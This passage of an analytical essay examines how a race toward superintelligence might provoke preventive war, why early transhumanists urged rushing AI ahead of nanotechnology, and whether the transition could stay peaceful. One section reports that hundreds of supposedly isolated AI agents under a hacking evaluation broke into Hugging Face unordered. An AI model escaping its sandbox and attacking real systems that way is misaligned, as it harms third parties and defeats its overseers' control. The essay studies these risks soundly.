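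The two-period example suggests why. If a state with such a monopoly thinks its rival would have only a 5% chance of winning a war today, it would prefer war as soon as it expected that chance to rise above 6%. War's cost alone would prevent it only if that cost exceeded three quarters of everything at stake, compared with a third when the two sides are evenly matched. American restraint in the late 1940s is evidence against taking these figures literally, since leaders also have moral objections to starting wars and don't know how they will end.

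A later RAND study of preventive attack connected the danger more closely with what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI concludes from it that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also give them a reason to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) similarly describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president during an imaginary AI crisis. Those who believed in a large first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive responses. Because the participants risked nothing, the exercise is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size.

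It would help to give leaders accurate information about the limits of a first-mover advantage, including Fearon's reasons for thinking that nuclear deterrence would survive. Keeping them ignorant would be a poor solution, because AI companies already advertise the power of their systems and an uninformed president might panic when a breakthrough came.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far a rival has got, and that a quicker and more transparent race might therefore reduce miscalculation. Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments neglect safety and security. Powell's reasoning also counts against Kreps's view, because the commitment problem gets worse when power shifts faster.

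### Policy up to late 2026

By late 2026 no government had openly attacked a rival's laboratory or data centre to keep it from building superintelligence. The United States has tried to slow China down mainly by restricting its access to advanced chips since October 2022. Like a preventive attack, these controls aim to weaken a rival before it becomes stronger, but they don't kill anyone and a later government can reverse them.

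American politicians increasingly describe the competition as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that satellites would easily find the site and that China would not wait for the result. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to the belief that makes preventive war attractive. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy them, in which case it would want to spy on their projects rather than destroy them.

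Taiwan is a more immediate danger. Its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island for reasons unrelated to AI. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Once at war, both sides would have fewer reasons to spare each other's data centres.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one narrow point, that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. An agreement to pace AI development together would be much more ambitious. Trump's objection to a slowdown, that China would gain an advantage, repeats Vinge's 1993 argument and applies to any slowdown that only one country adopts.

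Whether a joint slowdown could last depends largely on how governments see the risk. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse the choice between speeding up and holding back as a prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker, finding that rivals race even when they know it may ruin them both. If a catastrophe would hit a country equally hard whoever caused it, holding back offers little protection while the rival continues. The model's remedy is to share the winner's gains widely enough that coming second is no longer a disaster.

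Other writers are more hopeful. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that growing shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. This is plausible if leaders think the winner of the race would probably lose control of its superintelligence, because they would then see no benefit in winning. Leaders who think they could control it have a reason to keep racing, and leaders within a country may disagree about whether they could.

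A joint slowdown would also need inspectors. Brundage calls for common safety and security standards, with independent checks and penalties for violations. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that verification slows the race during development but creates instability near the end, when one side may try to break out. A slowdown agreement would thus be hardest to keep in the last months before superintelligence, when breaking it would bring the largest gain.

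## Dangerous technologies that arrive before superintelligence

An agreement to slow AI would leave other technologies free to advance. Around 2000, several transhumanists thought this was the best reason not to slow down. They expected weapons that could kill everyone to arrive within a decade or two, and thought a superintelligence was the best hope of a defence. In their view, AI had to arrive before the weapons, and anyone who delayed it was adding to the risk.

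### Drexler's replicators and shields

The idea for the feared weapon came from *Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. His version of molecular nanotechnology relied on the "assembler", a molecule-sized device with computer-controlled arms that would place reactive molecules exactly where a design required them. An assembler that could build almost any stable structure could also copy itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to make, as in Drexler's example, one assembler would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. With enough raw material, the copies would outweigh the Earth within two days.

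Bacteria can double quickly, but they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Drexler feared that artificial replicators would have no such enemies. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints, he imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", an accident later nicknamed grey goo. The same book credits him with the first discussion of safeguards for self-copying machines this small, although writers had worried about larger ones since the 1910s.

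Drexler's main safeguard was the "active shield", a system of defensive machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators as an immune system destroys germs. The shield would probably take longer to build than a dangerous replicator, because it would have to defeat every hostile design, including ones its builders never thought of, while an attacker would need only one that worked. Drexler wanted democracies to develop assemblers first and use their lead to prepare the defence.

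### Yudkowsky's deadline

In January 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that defence by active shields was "a pipe dream". He thought the shields might stop malfunctioning machines but would always lose to military ones. Nanotechnological weapons, in his view, would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, easier to develop unnoticed, better suited to a first strike and more rewarding to use. He expected deterrence to fail, and thought nuclear powers that felt threatened might attack before the new weapons were ready. He considered Gubrud's paper on arms races the only halfway sane analysis. He concluded that humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI".

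Billy Brown replied that even a nuclear war would only set industry back to its 1930s level for a couple of decades, and that a Singularity would still follow. Yudkowsky doubted that the second attempt at a Singularity would be safer. He guessed that the industrial base for nanotechnology would recover sooner than the Internet, which he needed for his AI project.

Forrest Bishop, a nanotechnology enthusiast on the list, disagreed that attackers would stay ahead. He wrote that the advantage had shifted between offence and defence throughout history, and that all the world's nuclear weapons would barely dent Mount Everest. Defenders, he argued, could dig deep or move to Mars. Bishop had a point about history, but the advantage can take decades to shift, and most people would have no way of reaching Mars during that time.

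In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and no other breakthrough sped it up. Drexler had predicted in 1995 that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. After reports of technical advances and large investments, Yudkowsky thought it had an even chance of arriving by 2010. He estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 and uploading in 2040.

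On these estimates, AI would come ten years too late. But he thought money and programmers could speed up AI far more easily than brain scanning, so he set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. He wrote that humanity was in no position to be "picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity it got. He also argued that if supporters of uploading sabotaged AI because they trusted minds that had started out human, both projects would be less likely to succeed and a nanotechnological war would be more likely.

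Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture how the disaster would unfold. He expected organisations to rush towards military uses, keep rivals out and then blackmail or attack them, while individuals tried to hack the systems or seize power. But he knew of no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, and couldn't say how governments, or even he, would react. His forecast of extinction therefore rested mostly on comparing an existing kind of weapon with a hypothetical one.

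He also planned for nanotechnology coming first. People could design survival stations in space beforehand, so that some of humanity would be out of range when nanotechnological weapons appeared. Programmers could also design a crude seed AI that would make up for its limited intelligence with the speed of nanotechnological computers. His model was the chess computer Deep Blue, which by his figures examined two billion moves a second against Garry Kasparov's two. He considered the seed AI the most effective precaution, though it meant running an untested AI on the fastest computers ever built during a crisis.

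Another option was to attach tiny devices to the neurons of a volunteer, who might become intelligent enough to rescue everyone else. Yudkowsky recognized that machines able to work safely inside a brain are harder to build than weapons and would probably come later. Finally, if the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, an archive in a place such as Australia could preserve what people knew about AI for the next attempt.

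### The gap between weapons and defences

Bostrom was more careful in the transhumanist FAQ of 2003, where he argued that simple engineering could make accidental grey goo extremely unlikely. He worried much more about replicators designed to destroy, and shared Joy's fear that a small group could make them. He thought a worldwide defence might be harder to build than a simple weapon, which could leave a "window of global vulnerability" before the defence was ready.

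To shorten this gap, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means trying to speed up protective technologies and slow down harmful ones. In biology, for example, governments would fund vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while trying to delay weapons. He preferred this to Joy's relinquishment because a ban would also delay defences and weaken the countries that obeyed it.

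The idea is much older than nanotechnology. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* compares the idea to the work of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who helped besieged cities and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. In the civilian version of Yudkowsky's plan, developers would put educational AI first and hold back applications that might cause mass unemployment.

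One part of Bostrom's proposal could make conflict worse. Where nobody could verify a ban on a military technology, he suggested making sure that countries "we regard as responsible" developed it faster than potential enemies. Every government regards itself as responsible, so if they all followed this advice, there would be an arms race.

Bostrom also wanted superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could help to build the defences sooner, he argued, whereas nanotechnology would do nothing to make superintelligence safer. Some arithmetic shows when this is a reason to hurry. Let *n* be the chance that, if nobody hurries, nanotechnology arrives first and destroys humanity. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity when it arrives, and assume that a safe superintelligence would end the danger from nanotechnology. If nobody hurries, the total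 risk is

*n* + *s* − *ns*

If people hurry and superintelligence comes first, the risk is only *s*. With *n* at 30% and *s* at 20%, hurrying cuts the total risk from 44% to 20%. But careless work may make superintelligence more dangerous, and if *s* rises above 44%, hurrying does more harm than good. The margin is much smaller if nanotechnology is unlikely to come first. With *n* at 2%, the risk without hurrying is 21.6%, so hurrying increases the total risk even if it only raises *s* from 20% to 22%.

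Bostrom wrote that it would be "unduly optimistic" to put the total chance of an existential disaster (one that wipes out intelligent life or permanently cripples its potential) below 20% in the period before people could become posthuman. He acknowledged that any such estimate is largely subjective. The figure covers nanotechnology, engineered diseases, AI, nuclear war and dangers nobody has thought of yet, and he did not give separate figures for *n* and *s*. The estimate may be a good reason to take precautions, but it isn't enough to decide which technology should come first.

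Superintelligence might not reduce the danger from nanotechnology. The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, warned that hackers with more than human intelligence could quickly break the safeguards on molecular manufacturing. A superintelligence in the wrong hands would then create the danger that Bostrom wanted it to prevent.

### The list after 11 September 2001

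Some Extropians already expected attacks on the scale of whole cities. Two days after the September 11 attacks, Yudkowsky wrote in *Impact on history* that with luck the Singularity would come "inside the decade", before anyone used weapons of mass destruction on a major city, but that he would not be surprised if humanity was less lucky. When he saw the news, he had been relieved that the headline did not report nuclear explosions in New York, Chicago and Washington.

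Mike Linksvayer replied that he would be "astonished" by such luck. He compared the attack to a pin prick and thought a dagger thrust was almost inevitable. He advised intelligent people to start making contingency plans. On the day of the attack, Brian Atkins, another founder of the Singularity Institute, had asked how many members now saw living near a major city as an unnecessary risk. Another subscriber answered that only cities with symbolic value were targets. Atkins feared that terrorists might come to treat any large concentration of Americans as a symbol.

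These reactions came from a few people within two days of a shocking event, so they don't show what the whole list believed. But they help explain why someone who expected to lose a city within ten years could think it safer to rush an AI project than to spend thirty years on a careful one.

No nuclear or biological weapon has destroyed a city since 2001. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of that year, and in 2013 the Syrian army killed hundreds of people with sarin in the suburbs of Damascus. Linksvayer was clearly wrong to call the destruction of a city all but inevitable, though twenty-five years without it do not prove that the risk was small.

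### A technology that did not arrive

Molecular nanotechnology has not arrived either. Many things are now called nanotechnology, including carbon nanotubes and structures folded from DNA, but Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on catastrophic risks, points out that none of them allows programmable manufacturing of objects large enough to see. Drexler had forecast that molecular nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. When Open Philanthropy (2015) interviewed him in January of that year, his molecular 3D printer, which would work in solution, was still only a proposal.

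Some chemists doubted from the beginning that Drexler's assembler could work. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2003 that no mechanical arm could place atoms as freely as Drexler imagined. Drexler answered that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines. Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive a decade before AI, but by 2026 AI was proving famous theorems and nobody had built an assembler. A team that took dangerous shortcuts to finish an AI by 2005 would have been trying to escape a weapon that still did not exist twenty years later.

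The argument for haste also rested on the assumption that an AI built quickly would be safe. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that keeping an AI sane was mostly a matter of "not doing stupid things", and he had already put most of the major precautions he could think of on a web page. In effect, he treated *s* as small and hardly affected by speed.

Yudkowsky later rejected that assumption. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), an essay about his younger self, he concluded that he should have refused to go ahead with AI until he knew it was safe. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. He now wants people to become more intelligent before anyone tries again to build it, although in 2000 he thought that raising human intelligence would be harder than creating AI.

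Bostrom's view changed less. In 2003 he called superintelligence "especially worth promoting". In *Superintelligence* (2014) he still saw an advantage in developing it before nanotechnology, but weighed this against the extra time a later arrival would give researchers to learn how to control it.

Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing did not need replicators that could survive outdoors, since fixed machinery in factories would be more efficient. The biographical page *Eric Drexler* reports that he has more recently researched AI risk. He developed an approach called Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialised systems do the work people expect from a single superintelligent agent. Active shields still have supporters. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes a "multipolar" version, which many parties would run together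 without a central authority.

### Weapons that AI itself brings closer

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought made the best-known recent version of the argument in their 2025 essay on compressing a century of progress into a decade. They expect nanotechnology to come late in that decade and see little value in preparing for it now. They worry more about weapons that could appear when AI can speed up research but cannot yet protect everyone from the results.

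Engineered diseases could spread faster than natural ones, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone they infect. Drones the size of a large beetle could carry explosives or poison. By one calculation, a single large aircraft hangar could hold one for each person on Earth. The volume seems about right, since eight billion drones of ten cubic centimetres each would take up 80,000 cubic metres, but the calculation leaves out how drones with such small batteries would reach their victims. Automated factories could also build far more nuclear warheads than the world has today.

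Rapid change would make all of these technologies harder to handle. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision within 24 hours would have been very different and far riskier.

In the argument of 2000, Yudkowsky and Bostrom treated nanotechnology as a separate field that AI could overtake. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, however, AI supplies the research that makes the weapons possible, so speeding up AI also brings the weapons closer. Developers must build weaker systems that help to design diseases or drones before they can reach superintelligence, so building AI first no longer avoids the danger.

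MacAskill and Moorhouse support a narrower version of the advice. They want developers to speed up particular protective uses of AI, for instance by collecting the data a defensive system would need, because even a few months could determine whether the defense is ready before the threat arrives.

### Software flaws found and fixed

Computer security offers the most evidence so far. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The models faced no human defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the network was well protected, and as recently as April no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

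AI agents have also attacked a real target. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Nobody had ordered the attack, but if the target had been a foreign defence ministry, its officials might have found that hard to believe.

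The figures for software as a whole look less alarming. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported that the number of security flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, but found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. If AI mainly helped attackers, that share should have risen.

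Even if the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stays constant, doubling the total doubles the number exploited, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. On the other hand, defenders know about recorded flaws, and much of the increase comes from people looking for flaws in order to repair them, though repair is the weak point. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) described a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Until the maintainers repair the rest, there is a gap of the kind Bostrom described, though much less deadly.

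### Engineered diseases

In biology the gap would last longer. A company can repair a program in days, whereas the first Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, which was a record for speed. Bostrom's FAQ cited a warning from 2002, when researchers at Stony Brook built the polio virus from a sequence on the Internet and used it to paralyse mice.

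Making a biological weapon takes more than knowing a pathogen's genetic sequence. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but the anthrax it sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody died. An AI that could point out such mistakes would remove one of the main protections against amateurs. In 2025 the research group SecureBio tested practical laboratory knowledge with difficult virology questions. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialties.

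Good answers from AI have not yet enabled novices to do a virologist's laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the Internet. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but the difference could have been chance. The result is reassuring about the AI of 2025, but less so about the much stronger models of late 2026.

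A contagious weapon is poorly suited to armies because it may infect the country that released it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would suit blackmailers who care little about their own lives, since their threats would be easier to believe. A government facing such a group would have a strong motive to search homes, monitor laboratories and close borders, and many of the people it searched would be innocent.

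Governments can prepare without knowing which technology will come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect new diseases early. These measures would also help against natural epidemics, and governments could adopt them without speeding up the development of superintelligence.

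## Reasons to expect a calm passage

Ray Kurzweil accepted that these dangers were real, and in *The Singularity*, a talk published in March 2001, he said that Bill Joy was right to discuss them. But he expected neither war nor ethical debate to stop the trend, and his books describe a future in which people adopt the technology willingly and grow richer.

His writings are the main source for the view that the years before superintelligence could be fairly peaceful. People might merge with machines, share in the new wealth, get used to what once alarmed them, or hardly notice what was coming. These processes would need years to work, unlike a takeoff that stays calm because it is too fast for anyone to panic.

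### Merging by small steps

In the 2001 talk, Kurzweil said superintelligence would result from "thousands of little steps", each a sensible next version of some company's product, rather than from one laboratory working alone. His Scientific American article *Merging of Mind and Machine* cites the implants surgeons already use to treat deafness and Parkinson's disease as early steps towards a time when nobody can clearly distinguish humans from machines. Healthy people would later get implants too. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to remote computers in the 2030s, so that AI becomes part of them and no longer competes with them.

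If he is right, most voters would own some of the technology and lose something if a government banned it. Opponents would also find it hard to say whom they opposed, since a grandmother with a hearing implant and a lawyer with an artificial memory would differ only in degree.

But people can fight over a difference of degree. Ancestry is a matter of degree, yet in 1924 Virginia passed a law that sorted its whole population into white and "colored" and forbade marriage between the two groups. De Garis expected his Terrans to draw such a line, and to attack sooner as Cyborgs became a common sight.

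Small steps for each buyer can also add up to a large gap between buyers. Kurzweil says in his 2024 book that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. If brain enhancements improved at that rate, a person with a five-year-old model would have about a thirteenth of the added capacity of a neighbour with a new one. A person with no enhancement would be much further behind.

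A more serious problem is the gap between Kurzweil's dates for AI and for human enhancement. He expects AI to pass as human in a demanding conversation test by 2029, and people to merge with it during the 2030s. For some years, workers would be unable to enhance themselves to keep up with machines that could do their jobs. He concedes that many of them will suffer economically. By late 2026 AI was proving famous theorems, while brain implants were still medical devices for a small number of patients.

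A looser kind of merging has gone much further. Kurzweil already counted the devices in people's pockets as a form of intimacy with technology in 2001, and over a billion people now use AI. These users have a practical reason to oppose a complete ban, which may help explain why Americans have asked for slower development rather than an end to it. But people can resent a technology they depend on, like the young mathematicians who paid for AI subscriptions and disliked using them.

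### Progress through wars and depressions

Kurzweil's best-known graph shows how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money could buy each year. The line rises throughout the twentieth century with hardly a dip. A speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a Stanford talk, found this steadiness the most encouraging thing about the graph, because the trend seemed to have "absolutely no coupling to the economy".

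Kurzweil makes a similar claim about the economy as a whole in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited," from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He treats the Great Depression as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which output returned to where it would have been without the Depression. The trend in computing has continued despite a financial crisis and a pandemic. By his figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2005.

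Evidence that technology keeps improving doesn't show that people live in peace while it does. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, and the economy didn't return to its earlier trend until roughly 1942. Calculations got cheaper during those years, but that didn't help a farmer who lost his land in 1931. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people and also sped up computing, because governments paid for machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. Computing power could therefore rise smoothly through every conflict described so far, except one bad enough to destroy the industry.

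Continuity might still calm people indirectly, if opponents decided that resistance was useless. Kurzweil compared ethical debates to stones in a stream that the water runs around, and said these debates had not delayed any biological technology by even a week. Five months later, President Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, and the restriction lasted until 2009. But Kurzweil had also predicted that scientists would get around the dispute by making such cells from skin. Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto did this with mouse cells in 2006 and human cells in 2007.

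When their work was blocked, stem-cell researchers had another way to continue because biology laboratories are numerous and fairly cheap. The most advanced AI needs chips that only a few factories can make, so a government or a war could block its development more easily.

The belief that progress is inevitable can also make conflict more likely. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) explain that Kurzweil gets his smooth curve from a series of technologies, each of which improves quickly and then levels off as a new one takes over. They argue that anyone who calls the outcome inevitable needs strong evidence, because the next technology has to arrive each time. They add that people who believe the outcome is inevitable feel pressure to reach it first, much as Vinge had said of governments.

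### Paying the losers

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. AI then doubles output to 200, but wages fall to 20 and owners receive 180. Taxing the owners 40 units, or 22% of their income, and giving it to the workers would restore what the workers had lost. The owners would keep 140, three and a half times what they had before. If growth is fast enough, nobody needs to end up poorer, so people have less reason to fight.

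According to a review from the Cato Institute, Kurzweil expects the new abundance from automation to pay for a deeper safety net. He cites an estimate that existing technology could automate 63% of working time in developed economies, and thinks half of that replacement could happen by 2030, too soon for many people to retrain. According to *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil*, a review on LessWrong, he expects every developed country to have a basic income by the early 2030s and every developing country by the end of that decade. His evidence is that American spending on the safety net has risen every decade, whichever party was in power.

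That record is encouraging, but most of the money goes on pensions and medical care for the old, who vote in large numbers and feel they have paid for their benefits. A translator who loses her work at thirty-five belongs to a smaller and less organised group. At the end of 2026 no country paid all its adults a basic income large enough to live on.

The money also has to come from people who may be able to refuse. Workers have often won a share of new wealth because employers needed their labour and governments needed their taxes and military service. Machines that replace workers weaken all of these sources of bargaining power, leaving workers with the vote. Oil has had a similar effect in some countries, because a government with oil revenue depends less on taxpayers. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it saved much of the money in a public fund. Equatorial Guinea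 was a dictatorship when its oil boom began in the 1990s. Its income per head became one of the highest in Africa, but most of its people stayed poor.

Voting helps even less when the people who lose out live abroad. If an American company's AI replaces call-centre staff in Manila, the profits are taxable mainly in the United States, where the staff cannot vote. The Philippine government would have to support them just as one of its largest industries shrank.

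Some losses are hard to repair with money. The economist Fred Hirsch pointed out in 1976 that some goods are valued for the rank they give, such as a place at the best university or a house with the best view. If everyone's income doubles, there are still no more places in the top tenth. Kurzweil hopes that technology will make people more equal. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements, he predicts that AI will lower the price of everything, including housing, and notes that anyone can now rent systems that only governments used to have. But cheaper building materials would not add land in the most desirable places, such as beside Central Park.

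Merging could create new goods of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bioenhancement, and the Singularity* (Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, 2016), the historian Michael Bess predicted that people would compete keenly for the most sophisticated enhancements. An artificial memory that helps its owner win a promotion loses much of its value once every colleague has one. Kurzweil himself observed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that some people wanted to stay unenhanced and still keep their place at the top of the "intellectual food chain", a combination that no payment can give them.

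Compensation might not satisfy Americans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to protect the country's workers, and if they meant protecting jobs, a monthly cheque will not be enough.

### Test-tube babies and modified food

People often get used to things that shocked them. The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. In the early 1970s James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, had warned that all hell would break loose if researchers succeeded, but it did not. In a Gallup poll in August 1978, 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. In 2024 Gallup found that 82% considered it morally acceptable and 10% morally wrong. The comparison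 is rough because the questions differ, but opposition clearly shrank. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children, and clinics stopped treatment. Within three weeks, the state's conservative legislature passed a law to protect the clinics.

Europeans did not get used to genetically modified food in the same way. The first large shipments of modified soya arrived from the United States in 1996, and from late 1998 until 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops. In a 2010 EU survey, 61% of people disagreed that their country should encourage such food and 23% agreed. In 2015, more than half of the member states chose to keep modified crops out of all or part of their territory. By then, scientific reviews had found no evidence that the approved foods were more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones.

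One difference was who benefited. An infertile couple got a child, and their friends and relatives could see the child was healthy. Modified soya helped farmers control weeds, but shoppers got food that was no better and hardly cheaper. They lost nothing by refusing it, because ordinary food was still on sale.

People also had more choice about IVF than about modified food. Nobody had to use IVF, but exporters mixed modified soya with ordinary soya, and it ended up unlabelled in bread and biscuits. British supermarkets did clearly label a purée made from modified tomatoes, and they charged less for it. It sold well from 1996 until the wider controversy ended its sale in 1999.

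Shoppers also had a recent reason to distrust official assurances about food, though it had nothing to do with modified crops. In March 1996, after years of saying that British beef was safe, the government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people.

AI resembles IVF for the person who chooses to use it and genetically modified food for nearly everyone else. A student can choose whether to use a chatbot, but she cannot easily refuse the software that sorts her job application, and nobody could opt out of living in a world with superintelligence. If the comparison holds, people should grow comfortable with the AI they choose to use while continuing to object to the AI that others impose on them.

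The survey evidence broadly fits. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who had tried ChatGPT rose from 18% in the summer of 2023 to 34% in early 2025. Over about the same period, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed, from 52% to 50%. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed people in 47 countries for a 2025 report and found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share who were worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%.

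Differences by age also suggest that familiarity with AI does not calm people. Fortune reported that Americans under 30 were more concerned about the pace of AI than those over 60, although younger people use it more. But younger people have more of their working lives ahead of them, so fear about jobs may outweigh any calming effect.

Many Americans also lack trust in politicians to handle AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's late-September survey of 2,140 American adults, in which only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. When asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

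People also had decades to get used to IVF, because the procedure still does essentially what it did in 1978. AI changes every few months, and someone who has accepted a program that writes letters may not accept one that replaces her whole department. Diplomatic Courier's *AI Futurist Runs Amok* argues against Kurzweil that if change is as fast as he says, society and politics will have no time to adjust. Kurzweil answers in his 2024 book that people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt, which again depends on the merger arriving in time.

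### Noticing late

In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil uses a story to illustrate how exponential growth escapes notice until it is nearly complete. A man stays at home to make sure that lily pads don't cover his lake. The pads double every few days, but for months he sees only small patches. With less than 1% of the lake covered, he decides it is safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings later, the pads have covered the whole lake and his fish are dead. Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives the Internet as a real example. The public knew nothing of it in the 1980s, when it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers in two years, but everybody noticed a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same time.

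People who haven't noticed superintelligence coming will not organise against it, so inattention keeps the peace for a while. But it also delays preparation, because politicians seldom spend money on a problem their voters haven't heard of. Basic income, retraining and international inspection all take years to set up, and if work on them starts only when the public notices the problem, they may not be ready in time.

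In the United States, this kind of calm had ended by the autumn of 2026. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and candidates in major midterm races were arguing about data centres. The poll doesn't show how much people care, though, and a voter who thinks AI is moving too fast can still choose a senator because of the price of petrol.

Many people may also be both worried and resigned. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He added that he could do nothing to control AI and that it was "going to evolve". Someone who thinks this is unlikely to protest. But he might change his mind if a politician offered him a way to stop the trucks, and since 39% of adults trust neither party on AI, such a politician would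 have many voters to win over.
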